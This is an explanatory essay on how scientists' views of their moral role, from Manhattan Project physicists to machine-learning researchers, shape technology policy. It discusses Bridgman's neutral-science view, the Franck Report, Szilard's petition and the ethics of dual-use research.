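# How scientists' moral self-image influences their role in technology policy

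## What a moral self-image is and how it can affect policy

A moral self-image is a person's current view of how moral they are and what their moral role is. Many scientists who worked on weapons, dangerous microbes or artificial intelligence have described theirs in public. Some see themselves as discoverers who leave the use of knowledge to society. Others think they have a duty to warn, to build a dangerous technology before an enemy does, or to stay out of the work. Governments have relied on scientists for technical advice since the Second World War, so a scientist's view of their moral role can affect what officials learn, which options they consider and sometimes what they decide.

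### A short chronology

- 1939: Albert Einstein signs a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August, about the possibility of an atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard had persuaded him to write. Both feared that Germany would get there first.
- 1942–1945: The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, employs scientists at several sites. Those at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago work on reactors and plutonium. Those at Los Alamos, New Mexico, design the bombs under J. Robert Oppenheimer.
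- August 1945: The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Scientists from the project begin to organise and lobby.
- 1949–1950: The government's General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists, advises against a crash programme for the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. President Harry Truman goes ahead.
- 1963: The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests everywhere except underground.
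- 1975: Biologists meet at Asilomar, California, to discuss safety rules for recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms.
- Today: Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their scientists are employees of firms that sell what they build.

### How psychologists measure it

The best-developed measure of moral self-image comes from *The Moral Self-Image Scale* (Jordan, Leliveld and Tenbrunsel, 2015), which defines the concept as a person's "dynamic and malleable moral self-concept". Its questionnaire covers nine traits: caring, compassionate, helpful, hard-working, friendly, fair, generous, honest and kind. Respondents rate themselves on each trait from 1 (for example, much less caring than the person they want to be) to 9 (much more caring). Scores are therefore relative to each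 respondent's own ideal, and they can shift with recent behaviour. A man who has devoted his life to poor children may score below a banker who has just made a small donation, if the first man quarrelled with another driver that morning.

Older research on morality looked mainly for lasting differences between people. Jordan and colleagues placed moral self-image in the part of the self-concept that responds to events, and tested this in three experiments with business students in the Netherlands. The students filled in the scale at least 15 hours before coming to the laboratory and again after the experimental manipulation. In one experiment they received a fake score that ranked their morality far above or far below other people's, and in another, fake feedback about how close they were to their own ideal. In the last, with 107 students in the analysis, they recalled deliberately helping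 someone, deliberately harming someone, or going to the grocery store. Ratings rose by 0.11 points after the memory of helping, fell by 0.21 after the memory of harming, and barely changed after the memory of grocery shopping.

These are small movements on a nine-point scale, and even they need to be treated with caution. The students who got the flattering ranking had started with lower ratings than the others, so some of their rise may be ordinary drift back towards the average, as Jordan and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also always gave the moral self-image scale first after the feedback, which made a change more likely to show up there than in the other measures. In the two later experiments, the before and after scores correlated at 0.83 and 0.75, so students who rated themselves highly the first time mostly did so again. People seem to have a fairly steady moral self-image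 that events shift slightly. We have only biographies to suggest how far Hiroshima, or a decade of public praise, might move a scientist's.

The scale also covers only half of what matters for policy. Its traits concern how morally good a person feels, not what the person thinks a scientist is for. Two physicists could both score exactly 5 even if one believes his only job is to discover and the other believes she must warn the public. The evidence for how scientists see their role comes from what they have said and done. In *The social conscience of scientists*, the physicist and Nobel peace laureate Rotblat (1999) listed the maxims that scientists had used to describe the detached role, including "science is neutral" and "scientists are just technical workers". These maxims are as much claims about responsibility as descriptions of research.

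### One scientist and five things to keep apart

Suppose a virologist called Tolland is working out which mutations would let a bird flu virus spread between mammals. Her moral self-image this week is that of a careful, honest person who protects public health.

Tolland's moral identity is how much being moral matters to her sense of who she is, which is distinct from her moral self-image. Aquino and Reed (2002), in *The Self-Importance of Moral Identity*, defined it as a self-conception organised around a set of moral traits. They argued that it stays relatively stable when it is deeply held, although a situation can activate or suppress it. The nine traits in the later scale come from their survey of 228 business undergraduates, who listed the qualities of a moral person. Aquino and Reed merged the 376 answers into 19 traits and kept the nine that at least 30 per cent of the students had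 mentioned. In three American samples, Jordan and colleagues found that the importance people attached to having these traits was practically unrelated to their moral self-image (correlations between −0.07 and 0.05). So Tolland may believe that she is falling short, or be quite content, however much she cares about being good.

A scientist's reputation is what colleagues and officials think of her. Concern for reputation can look like conscience to others, and it may explain some behaviour that psychologists once attributed to self-image. One example is moral licensing, the proposed effect by which acting well makes people freer to act badly afterwards. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) pooled 115 experiments and found the effect only when others were watching.

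Professional norms are what Tolland's field expects of her. *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (Douglas, 2003) lists honest reporting of data, sharing important results, answering valid criticism, reviewing other people's papers and training students. She could meet all of these expectations without asking who might misuse her list of mutations.

Her actual responsibility doesn't depend on her opinion of herself. If the laboratory's air filters are faulty and she never had them checked, she is still responsible, even if her conscience is clear. A favourable self-image is weak evidence that she has met her responsibility, because nearly everyone has one. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) had online participants rate themselves and the average person on a range of traits. For trustworthiness, participants gave themselves a mean rating of 6.1 out of 7 and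 the average person 4.3. Some of that gap is defensible, since people know less about strangers than about themselves and may sensibly rate them near the middle. Tappin and McKay estimated how large the defensible part was and found that virtually all of the 270 people in their main analysis had inflated their moral qualities beyond it. Jordan and colleagues' tables also show that people who were readier to excuse harmful conduct tended to have a marginally better moral self-image (a correlation of about 0.15).

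### Role responsibility, general responsibility and dual-use research

Tolland's actual responsibility is made up of role responsibilities, which come with a job or office, such as a scientist's duty to report data accurately, and general responsibilities, which everyone has. Taking on a role usually adds duties without removing any, as when a person becomes a parent. Douglas gives the defence lawyer as an exception. A lawyer need not report a client's past crime, though other people should, and this is tolerable because the justice system gives the job of uncovering crime to somebody else. Much of the argument about neutral science is over whether being a scientist also removes some general responsibilities or only adds duties.

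The general responsibilities that matter most for research are the duties not to be reckless or negligent. In the definitions Douglas takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a reckless person knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, while a negligent person creates one without knowing it, when they should have known. A landowner who burns off a field in a dry summer and never thinks about how to contain the fire is negligent. If he sees the danger and lights the match anyway, he is reckless. Tolland is in the same position as the landowner with her filters.

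The usual legal standard would require Tolland to foresee whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Douglas thinks this may be easier to settle for scientists than for the public, because scientists belong to close communities that constantly discuss the implications of their work. This argument is convincing for accidents but less so for deliberate misuse, which depends on the plans of people Tolland has never met.

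Dual-use research has results that can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends, so misuse is its special problem. Health agencies could use Tolland's list of mutations to spot a dangerous strain early, but someone could also use it to make such a strain. Her intentions don't remove that risk, because the potential for harm lies in the results. Douglas holds that scientists should weigh the good such knowledge could do against the harm, and act so that the good outweighs the harm. Scientists are reckless if they go ahead when the likely harm is too great.

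### From self-image to policy

A self-image can first matter when a scientist chooses what to work on. Tolland may turn down a defence contract because she does not think of herself as someone who makes weapons. Rotblat repeated the physicist Hans Bethe's call for scientists everywhere to refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction. How much a refusal achieves depends heavily on whether anyone else can do the job.

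A scientist already working on a project has to decide whether to stay. She will stay and object in meetings if she sees herself as a loyal critic, but leave if she cares most about avoiding complicity. Her choice affects who is present for the next decision.

Scientists' self-image can also affect policy through their advice, a less visible route and possibly a more important one. If Tolland regards herself as a technician, she may answer the minister's question about vaccines and not mention the filters, since nobody asked. If she regards herself as a guardian of the public, she may mix political judgement into her virology without saying which is which. Herman Wolk, a historian at the headquarters of the American nuclear strike force, complained of this in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (1962). He wrote that scientists in the test ban dispute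 agreed that a country could muffle an underground explosion, but Bethe and his opponent Edward Teller disagreed about whether to trust the Soviet government, a question physics could not settle.

Scientists can also bypass officials by writing articles for the public, founding organisations or lobbying legislators. Wolk treated advising and advocacy as the two levels on which scientists had entered American politics.

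Whichever route a scientist takes, officials' impression of the scientist affects how they receive the message. Wolk attributed the scientists' peace campaigns partly to guilt over the bomb and concluded that their political insight was no better than anyone else's. A reader who shared his view could dismiss a sound technical warning because it came from a visibly troubled man. Decision-makers also cite research to legitimate views they already hold, a practice that *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) describes as "symbolic use". A minister who has already decided to close Tolland's laboratory may quote her moral anguish at length, even though it did not affect the decision.

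### Two tests

Scientists who speak, and even scientists whom officials quote, may have had no effect, so it helps to grade influence in four steps.

1. Heard: the people with power over the decision received the scientist's view and understood it.
2. Option: the scientist put a course of action on the table that officials would otherwise not have considered.
3. Decision: officials chose differently from how they would have chosen without the scientist.
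4. Outcome: the changed decision made a difference in the world, for instance fewer weapons or a safer laboratory.

Landry and colleagues used a longer ladder of the same kind in a survey of Canadian social scientists, with six rungs that run from sending results to practitioners up to practical application. The respondents rated their own influence, which is an important weakness here because scientists who think of themselves as the conscience of a nation are poor judges of whether the nation listened. The two upper grades require evidence of counterfactual influence, the difference between what was decided and what would have been decided without the scientists' intervention. Minutes, drafts and the order of events are better evidence of this than memoirs. Even when scientists change a decision, it may not have the intended outcome. Tolland might persuade her government to keep the mutations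 secret, but a laboratory abroad could publish the same list a month later.

The other test is whether the influence helps or distorts. A moral self-image helps if it leads a person to notice or say something true and relevant that they otherwise wouldn't have, and it distorts if the person bends the evidence or the advice to fit it. Suppose Tolland sees herself as a protector of the public. If this leads her to have the filters checked when no rule requires it, and she finds the fault, her self-image has helped. If she then tells the minister that an escape is likely, when her data show only that it is possible, the same self-image has distorted her advice. Silence can distort too, as when the technician leaves out a risk the minister plainly needed to know about.

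Applying this to real people is harder, because we have to judge what they would have noticed anyway. Before the first atomic test, Bethe examined whether the explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and worked out that it could not. Douglas rightly treats this as a striking example of scientists meeting their general responsibilities. But a physicist with no particular view of his moral role would also have had a strong interest in the answer.

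## The claim that scientists discover and society decides

Bethe's calculation was a physics problem that few people outside the field could have solved. What the government should do with a working bomb was a different kind of question, and several of the scientists who built it thought it wasn't theirs to answer. They saw themselves as discoverers who find out what is true or possible and leave its use to society.

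Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who taught Oppenheimer and won the Nobel Prize in 1946, gave this view its fullest defence. In *Scientists and Social Responsibility*, a talk he gave in 1946 and published the next year, he denied that scientists have a moral obligation to make sure society uses their discoveries well. He thought such an obligation would give society a right to make demands on scientists and punish those who failed to meet them, which he considered incompatible with a free society. In 1948, *Time* magazine quoted him as saying, "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there." According to Jalloh's *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* (2024), Bridgman wanted politicians and policymakers to control discoveries such as atomic energy with the tools they already had.

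Oppenheimer had defended the bomb in similar terms in *Farewell, Los Alamos* (1945), a speech he gave to the Los Alamos scientists on 2 November. He listed the motives people had given for joining the project, including fear of a German bomb, curiosity and a sense of adventure, and then called the work "an organic necessity". He said that scientists could not stop such a thing because they believe it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind the greatest possible power over it. Mankind, he said, would then use that power "according to its lights and its values".

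### The argument

Nobody in this group set out the whole case in one place, but their reasons fit together as an argument with four premises:

1. Scientists cannot foresee how people will use what they discover.
2. Other people choose the uses, so the responsibility is theirs.
3. Scientists have no special competence in politics or war.
4. Science would suffer if scientists had to weigh the moral consequences of their work.

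People who say that scientists discover and society decides conclude that scientists may choose what to research and publish without considering how others will use their work. The philosopher Thomas Douglas calls this view scientific isolationism. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (2014), he distinguishes a full version, under which nobody needs to consider the uses, from a restricted version, which excuses only individual researchers and research groups. People who say that society should decide must mean the restricted version, since they expect governments to consider the uses.

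Thomas Douglas puts the burden of proof on the isolationist. We expect a company that sells household cleaning chemicals to consider whether its customers are making illegal drugs with them. Scientific knowledge is also a tool that people can use well or badly, so we need a reason to treat its makers differently.

### Whether scientists can foresee the uses

A researcher doesn't know in advance what she will find, and she can't be sure who will use the result. Marie Curie told an audience at Vassar College that when radium was discovered, nobody knew it would prove useful in hospitals.

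This uncertainty is real, but it is much greater in some cases than in others. Misuse is more likely if there is a clear way to turn a result into a weapon and some group is known to want one. A scientist can know that much without predicting anything in detail. Thomas Douglas compares her to a government deciding whether to let companies sell arms to rebels in a civil war. The government can't be sure what the rebels will do either, but few people would allow it to ignore the question. An isolationist could reply that such assessments take too much time to be worth making, but a specialist agency could do much of the work, and even a rule of thumb would help, for example that research with obvious applications in warfare is more likely to be put to military use.

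The physicists at Los Alamos didn't need to forecast how their work would be used, because the purpose of the project was to make a weapon. Most of what they did was probably not discovery. Oppenheimer told his colleagues in the same speech that the bomb had involved no revolutionary ideas and that none of them had learned very much, in a deep sense, from making it. The physicist Richard Feynman, who also worked there, recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that it was "not much science; it was mostly engineering". Some defenders of neutral science make this same distinction between science and engineering. The Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin said that cruise missiles were technology, not science, and that misuse was the business of "politicians, engineers and technologists". By his standard, the wartime physicists would have to answer for how the bomb was used.

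Scientists who say they cannot know how their discoveries will be used also tend to be confident about the benefits. Curie also said there was always a chance that a discovery would benefit humanity, and Oppenheimer had "very high confidence" in the peaceful applications of atomic energy. If scientists may count on benefits that nobody can yet specify, they should also take such harms into account. If they can foresee neither, they have no grounds for expecting the good to outweigh the bad.

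### Whether responsibility passes to those who choose the uses

An arms manufacturer can say that he doesn't intend anyone to misuse his weapons and isn't directly responsible if they do. Thomas Douglas accepts that this may weaken the manufacturer's obligation to consider how the weapons will be used, but most of us think the manufacturer still has one. The same goes for scientists, and Heather Douglas, the philosopher whose account of recklessness and negligence applied to Tolland's air filters, thinks their obligation is harder to escape than the manufacturer's. Outsiders may be able to control a technology, but knowledge changes what people can do as soon as they have it, and outsiders can't undo that once the research is complete. Scientists also make many choices that never appear in the published paper, such as how to classify an ambiguous result, and nobody else is in a position to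 consider the consequences of a mistake when those choices are made.

Feynman credited his best-known remark on responsibility to the mathematician John von Neumann, a colleague at Los Alamos. Futility Closet's *Unquote* (2014) prints two of his versions of the story. In one, von Neumann gave him the idea "that you don't have to be responsible for the world that you're in". Feynman said he had developed "a very powerful sense of social irresponsibility" as a result and had been a very happy man ever since. In the other, several of them were out walking, Bethe was worried about some social problem, and von Neumann said he felt no responsibility for such things. Feynman told both versions decades later, and he liked a good story, so they are better evidence of how he saw himself than of what von Neumann believed.

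Valiunas (2018), in *Richard Feynman and the Pleasure Principle*, called the advice apolitical and perhaps even amoral. It is fairly sensible as a remark about the world in general, because no one can be responsible for every social problem, and trying would leave time for little else. But this doesn't excuse people from responsibility for what they themselves are building, such as the bomb von Neumann and Feynman were working on.

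A scientist may also say that her choices make no difference, since somebody else would soon publish the same result. Thomas Douglas replies that individual scientists can sometimes delay research. In 2012, researchers working on bird flu agreed to pause some experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, although any of them could have broken it. Douglas adds that a person may have reason not to join a group that is doing wrong, even if her own contribution is insignificant.

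### Political competence

The premise about competence is the most modest of the four and contains the most truth. In *The Value of Science*, Feynman said that scientists do think about social problems from time to time but know they have no "magic formula" for solving them. The classic statement is by the four physicists of the Scientific Panel, which advised the government's Interim Committee on the bomb. Their *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 16 June 1945) said that scientists had "no proprietary rights" over the use of atomic energy and "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems it would bring.

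Bethe and Teller's later quarrel over whether to trust the Soviet government suggests that they were right about this. But a lack of special competence is only a reason for officials not to give a scientist's political opinions extra weight, not a reason for her to keep them to herself, let alone stop thinking about the matter. Most voters have no special competence in foreign policy either. Many of the questions officials ask are part technical and part political, and a scientist who declines the whole question withholds what she knows about the technical part. Oppenheimer gave the scientists at Los Alamos better advice. He told them to distinguish what they knew to be true from what they hoped was true, and warned that officials often phrase a question so that any answer is likely to mislead.

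Szilard had tried to persuade Teller to oppose immediate military use of the bomb. Teller's objection concerned scientists' authority more than their competence. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945), dated 4 July, he wrote that "the accident that we worked out this dreadful thing" should not give scientists a voice in how to use it, and that this responsibility had to pass "to the people as a whole".

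The idea that society should decide is the most attractive part of the discoverer's self-image because it is democratic. Being good at physics doesn't entitle a few hundred people to decide the fate of nations. But the public can only decide about something it knows of, and in July 1945 the American public didn't know that the bomb existed. Teller saw this problem and said that the only cause he felt entitled to work for was lifting the secrecy. He expected the government to do this once the military situation allowed, which probably meant after the bomb was first used. Until then, the only people who could decide on society's behalf were a small number of officials and the advisers they had chosen, some of whom were scientists.

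### Whether moral scrutiny would damage science

Bridgman believed that understanding nature takes everything a person has, and that those who attempt it "can dare to accept no handicaps". If he meant that knowledge matters more than anything else, the claim is easy to refute. Heather Douglas points out that we would then hand over our children for chemical testing, since controlled experiments on humans might be the only way to understand fully what a substance does to the body. Thomas Douglas adds that governments could fund hospitals and schools only to the extent that they helped science.

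It is more plausible that moral scrutiny would slow research, and that society would lose more from this than it gained. Heather Douglas agrees that science might become slower, and compares the scientist to a driver who arrives later because she drives carefully. She also thinks scientists would lose more if somebody else did the moral thinking for them. An ethics committee usually reviews a project once, but people who took over all responsibility for the consequences would need to follow the research at every stage and have the power to change it. A scientist who wants the freedom Bridgman valued therefore has to do at least some of the moral thinking herself.

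Jalloh defends Bridgman by comparing science to chess. A player may choose a weaker move to teach her opponent something, which may be kind but has no bearing on which move is best. Likewise, whether a theory would benefit society has no bearing on whether it fits the facts. This seems right about judging theories. But the rules of chess don't determine whether anyone should play, and the hard questions about the bomb were whether to build it and what to do with it. Jalloh accepts that these questions remain. On his reading, Bridgman thought people could take on responsibility for the results of science voluntarily or as citizens, but not because they were scientists. In practice this view is fairly close to Heather Douglas's, because scientists are also citizens.

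Bridgman mainly resisted compulsion. Thomas Douglas distinguishes isolationism from what he calls scientific libertarianism, the view that the state should give scientists wide freedom to choose their aims and methods. Someone can hold the second view without the first. Bridgman conflated them because he assumed that if scientists had a duty, society would have a right to enforce it. But there are many duties that nobody has a right to enforce, such as gratitude to a friend.

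Bridgman's own conduct was less detached than his essay. Jalloh documents that he consulted for the Manhattan Project, measuring how uranium and plutonium behave under very high pressure, and that this work contributed to the design of the type of bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. In March 1946 he wrote to Bethe about the nuclear tests planned for Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, worried that scientists had not done everything they could to rule out an explosion of the ocean itself. The explosion troubled him less, since it would hardly affect "a world of dead men", than the possibility that the public would later find out that the safety argument had been weak and turn against science. This fear led him to press for a safety check.

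### The division of moral labour

Thomas Douglas thinks the best case for restricted isolationism, which none of these physicists spelled out, is that we often achieve moral aims more efficiently by giving different people different responsibilities. A doctor does her best for the patient in front of her and lets the health system divide money fairly among all patients. Scientists could likewise pursue the truth while a public body assessed the uses of their work. This would avoid duplicated effort. The assessors could also have training in security and ethics that most scientists lack, and they could judge whole kinds of research at once.

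This division of labor justifies scientists in ignoring how their discoveries are used only if society is actually assessing those uses, not merely responsible for doing so. In 2014, Thomas Douglas doubted that it was. Ethics committees reviewed how researchers carried out their studies but generally didn't consider whether anyone might misuse the results, and neither did most funders.

His other condition is that, even if regulators do everything right, scientists should make at least a quick assessment when there is a clear and severe risk of misuse, because it would take little effort and might prevent something terrible. Most researchers could then ignore the uses of their work most of the time, which is a real concession to the isolationist. But it does not exempt Tolland, whose list of mutations carries this kind of risk, and it would not have exempted anyone at Los Alamos.

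Thomas Douglas imagines an agency that scientists could consult about likely uses of their work, while Heather Douglas doubts that anyone could fully replace the scientist's own judgement. Her position is stronger when the work is new. An agency could tell Tolland which groups are looking for a dangerous strain of flu, but not that last night's result had made one easier to build, because only she has seen the result.

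### The Panel's recommendation and Teller's letter

In June 1945, the physicists on the Panel were only advisers to the Interim Committee, which existed to think about the bomb. The Panel could have cited this division of moral labour and left the question of using the bomb to the Committee. But officials had asked the physicists for their view, so forming that view was now their moral responsibility.

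Compton and colleagues gave a definite answer. They recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the progress on atomic weapons before using them. They reported that their scientific colleagues disagreed about the first use. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, as the Franck Report had proposed, and others wanted the military use most likely to make Japan surrender. The Panel leaned towards the second group. It could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The disclaimer of special competence comes in the next paragraph.

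The four physicists have a fair defence. Advisers often give an opinion and then warn the reader not to give it too much weight. The physicists also reported the disagreement among their colleagues, when they could have presented a united front. Their disclaimer referred to the "general aspects" of atomic energy, so they may have been thinking of the long-term problems and not of the coming attack.

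I don't think this defence is enough. As physicists, they could say what an explosion over an empty stretch of land would look like. Whether it would persuade the Japanese government to surrender was a political and military question of the kind they claimed no competence to answer, and whether an alternative was "acceptable" was a moral one. If they meant the disclaimer seriously, they should have attached it to the recommendation and said how unsure they were. Instead, they gave officials a firm conclusion with hardly any reasoning, followed by a general expression of modesty. The Panel was not neutral about the aims either. Its opening paragraph recognised an "obligation to our nation" to use the weapons to help save American lives, which is the language of people who feel a duty to protect their country. Whatever its effect on the decision to bomb Japan, the memorandum is an example of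 distortion by the earlier test, because the four men disclaimed any special standing on a question they had just answered.

Teller told Szilard in a letter that he had no hope of clearing his conscience and that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. He denied that scientists should have a voice in how the bomb was used, yet in the same letter he argued that people had to understand that the next war would be fatal, and that for this purpose "actual combat use might even be the best thing". He later gave a different account of the episode.

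Teller could give an opinion in a private letter without claiming authority. The more serious problem is that he did not treat the two sides alike. He decided to "do nothing" about Szilard's objections, partly because he thought scientists had no business deciding such things and partly because he thought the objections were wrong. Only the second reason seems to have determined whether he kept working, since he wrote that he would quit if Szilard convinced him. So he accepted that scientists have to judge how their work will be used when deciding whether to take part, which an isolationist denies. His silence also favored immediate use, because the government was already preparing to use the bomb and only the opponents of immediate use needed scientists to speak up.

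### The same view in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers, who develop programs that learn from data, now defend themselves in similar ways. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) examines "social claims", statements in research papers about what a method can do in the world or how it will benefit society. For instance, researchers have described facial recognition as "closely approaching human-level performance", but an error by such a system led to the false arrest of Robert Williams, an American. Researchers usually support these claims only with scores on standard test data, and no one holds them to account if the benefits never appear.

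Kou and colleagues describe three beliefs that protect the arrangement in which scientists discover and society decides. One is that machine-learning scientists aren't responsible for justifying social claims, because they are trained in computation and nobody can predict who will use a general method. Kou and colleagues reply that scientists can do something without becoming social scientists. They also deny that outside pressure must harm free inquiry. In the 1980s, for example, AIDS activists objected to drug trials that used uniform groups of patients, and researchers developed an additional, scientifically valid approach closer to ordinary medical practice.

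Another belief is that authors could just delete the social claims from their papers. Kou and colleagues think this would change little, because funders and reviewers reward usefulness and would read it into the paper anyway. The last belief is that harm is too hard to trace back to a research paper, so the people who build and sell the products should worry about it. They reply that harm nobody has yet traced to a paper may still be traceable.

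Kou and colleagues argue their case without measuring how many researchers hold these beliefs, and they leave the causal links between claims and harms to future work. The researchers' position is also stronger than Kou and colleagues allow. Someone who finds a faster way to train models of every kind may have no idea whether hospitals or advertisers will use it. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program knows its patients and can test the program on them, so it can judge better than the researcher whether the program works there. Under Thomas Douglas's division of labour, the researcher may leave that judgement to the hospital, provided the hospital actually makes it and the method poses no clear and severe risk. Deleting the claims is also a more honest option than Kou and colleagues suggest. If an author writes that she has tested her method only on standard data and doesn't know whether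 it is useful for anything else, she is hardly to blame when a reader assumes it is.

But this defence covers only researchers who make no promises. One who tells a funder that her method will improve cancer diagnosis can't also say that its uses are impossible to foresee. Kou and colleagues ask only that she support her claim about diagnosis with evidence, as she would a claim about the method's accuracy.

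## The claim that those who know the danger must warn

In June 1945, the scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago knew that the army would soon have an atomic bomb and roughly what it would do to a city. Hardly anyone outside the project knew that it existed. Some of the scientists decided that this knowledge gave them a duty to warn. They saw themselves as something like a ship's lookout, who doesn't steer but has to shout when he sees rocks. Machine-learning researchers, by contrast, can often say honestly that they have no idea how people will use their methods.

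### The Franck Report

A committee at the laboratory under the physicist James Franck set out this view in a report to the Secretary of War. The argument of *The Franck Report* (1945) has four steps, the last of which the committee took for granted:

1. In the past, scientists could disclaim direct responsibility for the uses of their discoveries.
2. Nuclear weapons are far more dangerous than any earlier invention, and science cannot promise a defence against them.
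3. Only a small group of people knows about this danger.
4. People who know of a grave danger ought to tell those who can do something about it.

The committee concluded that its members had a duty to urge the government to recognise the political problems and prepare to deal with them.

The argument's opening step concedes more than the committee needed to. The committee's example of an earlier invention is flying, which it thought had so far brought "much more misery than enjoyment", and it is hard to see why the people behind such an invention should be free of responsibility. On Heather Douglas's account, scientists always had a duty not to be reckless, and the duty becomes more demanding as the possible harm grows. The bomb then differs from the aeroplane only in degree, and the argument works just as well without the concession. It also doesn't depend on the speakers being scientists.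 Someone who sees smoke coming from a neighbour's house has the same duty to warn, and the committee called its members "a small group of citizens".

The committee said that the project's scientists did not claim to speak with authority on national and international policy, and then wrote mostly about policy. Although this looks like the mistake the Scientific Panel made in the same month, the committee gave its reasons at length, so a reader who knew more about politics could check them.

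Those reasons were mainly strategic. Secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, because Russian scientists had understood the basic facts since 1940. Controlling the known uranium deposits wouldn't work either, because the Soviet Union was so large that it probably had its own. A bigger stockpile would offer little protection against a surprise attack, because an enemy could hide bombs in American cities and set them off together. The committee estimated that within ten years a bomb weighing less than a ton could destroy more than ten square miles of a city. It considered scattering American industry and population across the country, but the best protection was an international agreement with real inspections.

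The committee then asked how an attack on Japan without warning would affect the chances of an agreement. If an agreement was possible, such an attack would make other countries distrust the United States, so it would be better to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. If no agreement was possible, an arms race would start once the world learned that the bomb worked, so the United States should delay revealing it and extend its lead. The committee thought early use on Japan was unwise in either case, and if no agreement was possible, it was unwise "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations".

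This clever argument doesn't settle what the government should have done. A demonstration might be the best choice if an agreement was likely, but it was a poor one otherwise, since it too would start the race. Officials therefore had to judge the prospects of a deal with Moscow before they could follow the advice, and the committee claimed no authority on that kind of question. The committee saw the difficulty. It listed reasons against waiting, such as the risk that the government might struggle to win support for further research without a demonstration, and it asked the country's highest political leaders to weigh the matter.

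The Franck Report's technical forecasts were more accurate than its political ones. The report predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The report also questioned whether Americans would approve of using the atomic bomb first if they understood its effects. A Gallup poll in August 1945 found that 85 per cent approved of the bombing, although few of them can have understood the effects by then.

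### Szilard's petition

A month after the report, Szilard made a more openly moral appeal in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). He and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use atomic bombs against Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they wanted him to consider the moral responsibilities before deciding. They granted that atomic attacks "may very well be an effective method of warfare".

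Szilard had sent an earlier version to colleagues at Los Alamos and at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he described the petition as "based on purely moral considerations". He explained that arguments from expediency would need a thorough analysis of the post-war world, which a short petition had no room for. The final version of 17 July also includes, in brief, the Franck committee's strategic argument that American cities would be in constant danger if rival powers had the bomb without any controls. But the signers put this argument in moral terms, holding that the American lead in atomic weapons carried an obligation of restraint, and that a nation which set the precedent of using them might bear responsibility for the devastation that followed.

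In the letter, Szilard also compared scientists who kept quiet with ordinary Germans under the Nazis. Many of his colleagues blamed those Germans for not protesting, and hardly accepted the excuse that protest would have achieved nothing, even though protesters risked their lives. American scientists risked only the displeasure of the people in charge. Szilard's point is that if futility doesn't excuse people who were in danger, it can't excuse people who are safe, and this holds even if the bomb wasn't as bad as the Nazis' crimes. It is a good answer to a colleague who opposed the bombing but thought a petition was pointless, though not to one who had thought hard about the bombing and believed it was right.

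The signers of Szilard's petition may have risked more than he told them. Two lists in the army's files sorted them into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when their employment on the project had ended. Gene Dannen, who drew on the lists to publish the petition with the signers' job titles, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate, which is plausible but unproven.

Szilard made his best argument in one sentence near the end of his letter. He wrote that the scientists had a greater responsibility because the American people didn't know about the choice. He called the scientists "a sample of the population" and said they alone could form an opinion and declare it. His argument relies on their being citizens who happened to know about the bomb, not on their expertise. It is a good reply to Teller, who had said that the responsibility must pass to the people as a whole.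 In July 1945, the only people who knew enough to take it on were those working on the bomb and some officials and soldiers. But the argument only worked until the White House announced the bomb on 6 August, when other citizens could begin to form their own opinions.

### What might give scientists a special duty

The scientists kept warning after the secret was out. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Message*, about a thousand began to organise after the bombings. Almost all the federation's founders were ordinary researchers in their twenties and thirties. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), an undergraduate thesis on this movement, finds that its members claimed expert authority over "all things nuclear", including the politics. Critics often asked them to keep to established facts, but they were unwilling or unable to do so.

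The claim that scientists must warn of dangers they know about could rest on their knowledge, what they have helped to cause, or how much the public respects them. People tend to confuse these grounds, but they don't all justify the same conduct, which can include informing people of the facts, advising officials on what to do, or campaigning to pressure officials.

Scientists' knowledge is mostly a reason for them to inform others. If Tolland's latest result makes a dangerous flu strain easier to build, nobody else can report it. Their knowledge is also a reason to give advice when the options are technical. For example, a minister who wants to control dangerous flu by restricting the sale of a reagent may need Tolland to tell him that any laboratory could make the reagent itself. But knowledge gives scientists little reason to campaign, because once everyone has the facts, they have no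 advantage over other citizens, unless officials are hiding or misrepresenting those facts.

In a letter of January 1955 to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the German physicist Max Born appealed to his discipline's role in causing the danger. *Taking a Stand* (Nickerson, 2013), a history of how scientists came to join or avoid the campaign against nuclear weapons, quotes him as saying that he felt responsible "for what physics has collectively done", though he had never taken an active part in nuclear physics. His feeling is admirable, but responsibility doesn't spread so easily through a whole discipline, and a physicist who had worked on the bomb would have had a stronger case. Even then, causing a problem obliges a person to help without making them good at solving it. A driver who knocks down a cyclist has to stop and call an ambulance, but he shouldn't try to set the broken leg. Having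 caused a problem can therefore justify years of effort, including campaigning, but it gives listeners no extra reason to believe the campaigner. AI researchers who warn about systems they have built can usually appeal to their knowledge as well as their role in causing the danger.

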